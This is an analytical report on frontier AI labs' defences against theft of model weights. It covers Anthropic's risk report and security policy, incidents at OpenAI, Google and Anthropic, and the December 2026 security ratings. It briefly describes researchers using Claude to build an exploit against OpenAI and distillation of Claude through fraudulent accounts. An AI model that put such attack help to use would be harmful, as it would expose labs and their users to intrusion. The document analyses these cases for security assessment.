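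By August 2026 Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that it could not stop the strongest states. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, summarises an appendix on weight security in the company's second Risk Report, a public assessment that the new policy requires every three to six months. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, and states with new chains of zero-day attacks, from the scope of its protections, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. This admission is good evidence about Anthropic, because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness, but weaker evidence about the other labs, whose defences Anthropic cannot inspect.

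Anthropic expects theft to get harder to prevent. It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI is improving faster than defences, which helps motivated attackers. Theft also becomes more attractive as labs close the easier routes to a model's abilities. For example, a company that can no longer distil Claude through ordinary accounts has more reason to steal the weights.

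The report names ten controls, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts, and automatic refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved locations. According to rud.is, Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version and did not indicate which six. Keeping weak points secret is sensible, but it prevents readers from judging how well the controls work. The current RSP partly remedies this by requiring that an outside reviewer see the full text whenever a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold.

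On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The RSP sets this at twice the normal rate of progress, observed or expected, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), noted that the August report had already described signs of acceleration in models' ability to automate research.

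The 2025 policy would have required security against states for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Its threshold is worded differently from the new one, so Anthropic might not have reached both on the same day. But Anthropic admitted that it lacked such security, and only three months later it reached the kind of capability for which it had once promised it. This supports Aschenbrenner's warning that labs would start too late, at least for the one lab that has published enough to judge.

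On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. The policy did not require the delay, which shows that a lab can act alone and accept some disadvantage.

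However, the delay was a small sacrifice, and its benefit was probably small too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks may be enough to remove exceptions to existing rules or tighten the limits on outgoing data, but it is far too short to develop the specialised hardware that RAND's upper levels require. The weights of the models Anthropic has already trained remain exposed in the meantime.

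## What break-ins and outside reviews show

Anthropic has admitted that a capable state could get past its defences. The public evidence on whether any state has done so consists of a handful of incidents and some outside assessments. Outsiders have gained access to internal systems at OpenAI and a restricted model at Anthropic, and an engineer at Google took trade secrets. No one has publicly identified a foreign intelligence service as the thief in any of these cases.

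### OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer data, and it did not tell the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

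OpenAI has not published its evidence for that belief or explained how it found the intruder. Forum posts may reveal algorithmic secrets even when the weights are safe. Outsiders have not seen the posts, so they cannot tell whether the hacker learned anything a competitor would want.

TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* reports that Aschenbrenner called the break-in a "major security incident". He had written a memo to OpenAI's board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking information. He says the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also says the company told him that it dismissed him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the memo. OpenAI said that his security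 concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its security. Neither side is neutral about how well OpenAI protected itself.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Over about a year he took thousands of pages on the company's AI chips and on the software that lets thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. During that time he discussed a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founded another.

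In December 2023, Google noticed Ding uploading more files during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his older network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then found the main theft, more than a year and a half after it began. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

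Ding's theft from Google is the best documented of the incidents, because prosecutors had to prove it in court. However, a conviction for economic espionage requires proof only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, not that the government asked for it. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he offered to help the country build computing infrastructure. The files he stole described the machines Google uses to train its models, and the charges did not involve any model's weights.

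Aschenbrenner cited the case in 2024 to show how little skill such a theft took. Google's monitoring missed an employee who was not especially careful. The employee went to investor conferences, which a trained agent with the same access would probably have avoided.

### Three researchers at Hacktron

In 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI to test it. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, describes how they combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with another in the company's login system. This let them take over the accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including OpenAI employees. One employee's account led to an internal code repository. They got that far in less than 72 hours.

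The researchers avoided reading anything sensitive. They proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had got in, and reported the flaws. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours later and paid them $6,500. According to The Hacker News, the payment covered only the login flaw because the forum was outside OpenAI's bug bounty programme.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) treats the break-in as a sign of how vulnerable frontier labs are. That is fair for OpenAI's code. Hacktron needed three people and three days, far less than the ten experienced professionals and several months that RAND assumes for an SL3 attacker. But RAND grades the protection of model weights, which the researchers did not reach. They also chose not to look around the repository, so their work does not show which secrets a thief could have read there.

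Anthropic's Claude did much of the difficult work. The Opus 4.8 version found the forum flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the researchers used it to build a working one overnight. RAND set the staff and budgets of its attackers in 2024, but a small team with a model like Opus 5 can now do what once took a larger team. A lab that leaves its defences unchanged may become easier to break into each year.

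Defenders can use the same models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. It learned this when its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI now uses its models to help secure its code and is also working on basic controls.

OpenAI had also suffered a real attack a few months before Hacktron published its account. In May 2026 it disclosed that malicious code in TanStack, a set of tools for programmers, had infected two employees' devices and got into some of its internal repositories. OpenAI said the attackers had extracted a limited number of login credentials but no other information or code. The company noticed and contained the intrusion, but the attackers had tampered with software that many companies use, so the incident is a weak test of whether OpenAI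 would notice a patient intruder who targeted it specifically.

### Unauthorised users of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic restricted the release because hackers could misuse the model. Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, reports that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to the model the same day.

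The group, which included someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, reached the model through an outside supplier's systems. Bloomberg revealed the access about two weeks later, after a member of the group demonstrated the model to its journalists. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of intruders in its own systems.

Anthropic could cut off these people's access to Mythos because they did not have a copy of it. Someone who steals the weights can keep running the model indefinitely. But even temporary access to a model that finds software flaws could do lasting damage, because a hostile user could still exploit those flaws after being cut off. The incident also supports Anthropic's warning that every additional supplier gives attackers another target.

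### Copying without a break-in

Chinese companies have copied some abilities of American models through distillation, which requires only access to the models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would look normal for a busy customer. A lab can see the pattern only by comparing many accounts, as RAND had recommended.

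DeepSeek was responsible for more than 150,000 of these exchanges, or about 1 percent. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* says they focused on basic logic and alignment techniques. In an April memorandum, the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models, and US agencies issued their own warning in September.

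Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to count the exchanges, but outsiders have to trust its claim about who was behind the accounts. If that claim is right, the campaigns are weak evidence that these three companies did not have Claude's weights, since a company that could run Claude on its own computers would have little reason to open thousands of false accounts. An intelligence service could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself.

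### What silence can prove

No lab, court or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier lab's weights. The closest thing to confirmation comes from unnamed lab insiders, who told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing weights, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

A lack of confirmed thefts could mean that the labs' defences work or that the thieves are skilled enough to avoid detection. It is stronger evidence that no theft has happened if a theft would probably have become public. If someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen a lab's weights, and that such a theft would have had a 20 percent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of reports should lower their estimate only to about 44 percent. If a theft would have had an 80 percent chance of becoming public, their estimate should fall to about 17 percent.

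The incidents suggest that the lower figure is closer to the truth. Ding attracted attention to himself, the Hacktron researchers reported their own break-in, and a member of the Mythos group spoke to journalists. A competent intelligence service would do none of this. The victim may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about the break-in at its forum.

There are some reasons to expect a large theft to become public eventually. The thieves would have to move a very large file and then run the model somewhere, and American intelligence might learn of either. Officials who want stricter security would have a motive to publicise it, although they might stay silent to protect their sources.

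In June 2024, Aschenbrenner made a forecast about secrets rather than model weights: the labs would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without a publicly confirmed case. The forum break-in and Ding's main theft both happened before the forecast, so neither supports it. Distillation happened during the period, but it copies a model's abilities and reveals at most hints about how the lab trained it.

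The forecast is therefore unconfirmed, but the public record cannot show that it was wrong. Rapid progress in China would not prove theft either. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, and published a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to train it. The four-month gap is short enough to make theft conceivable, but it is also consistent with capable researchers already working on the idea and learning from o1 that it could succeed. An investigator would need evidence such as copied code, internal documents or a witness to tell which happened. Aschenbrenner also did not define which breakthroughs were "key", so people might have disagreed about whether he was right even if a leak had been confirmed.

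### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify them. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

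The difference between SL3 and just below SL3 matters for keeping out criminals, but it matters little against states, because RAND designed SL4 and SL5 for defending against them. The reported ratings also cover only two companies, not Google DeepMind.

Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because outside reviewers could have missed controls that the company keeps secret or weaknesses that only its staff can see. The true level might therefore be higher or lower.

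The objection does not help Anthropic much on the question of theft by states, because the company had said in August that it could not stop the most capable ones. Even Rosen's stricter judgement fits Anthropic's published policy, since SL3 covers the insiders with the most access and ASL-3 does not. The company may do more than it promises, but it has not claimed to meet SL3 in full. OpenAI has said less about which attackers it can stop, so the ratings add more to what was known about it, but there is also less public evidence to check them against.

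In 2025 Gladstone AI, the firm of Harris and Harris, made the much stronger claim that China had almost certainly penetrated all the labs. It relied mainly on interviews, including some with current and former lab staff. Interviews are a good way to learn that a lab ignores warnings or gives too many people access, but they are weak evidence that a foreign service is inside every lab, because most employees would not know. To establish that, investigators would need to examine the networks or have intelligence from the Chinese side.

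The labs have done little to help outsiders judge such claims. When The Washington Times (2024) asked about Gladstone's earlier findings, Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. Edouard Harris told the newspaper that security was "far lower" at smaller labs.

Rosen proposes measures similar to those in RAND's upper levels. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, although this could slow their work. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks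 the labs could do much more by themselves and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Both want more pressure or help from government, but Aschenbrenner goes further and calls for something close to a government project.

The ratings came out the same week the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that US officials saw no immediate or widespread danger, but that states may be collecting encrypted messages now to read later. A spy who stole these discoveries could start trying to decrypt those messages without stealing a model. A method for breaking encryption, like a training method, could fit in a document short enough to get past a lab's limits on outgoing data.
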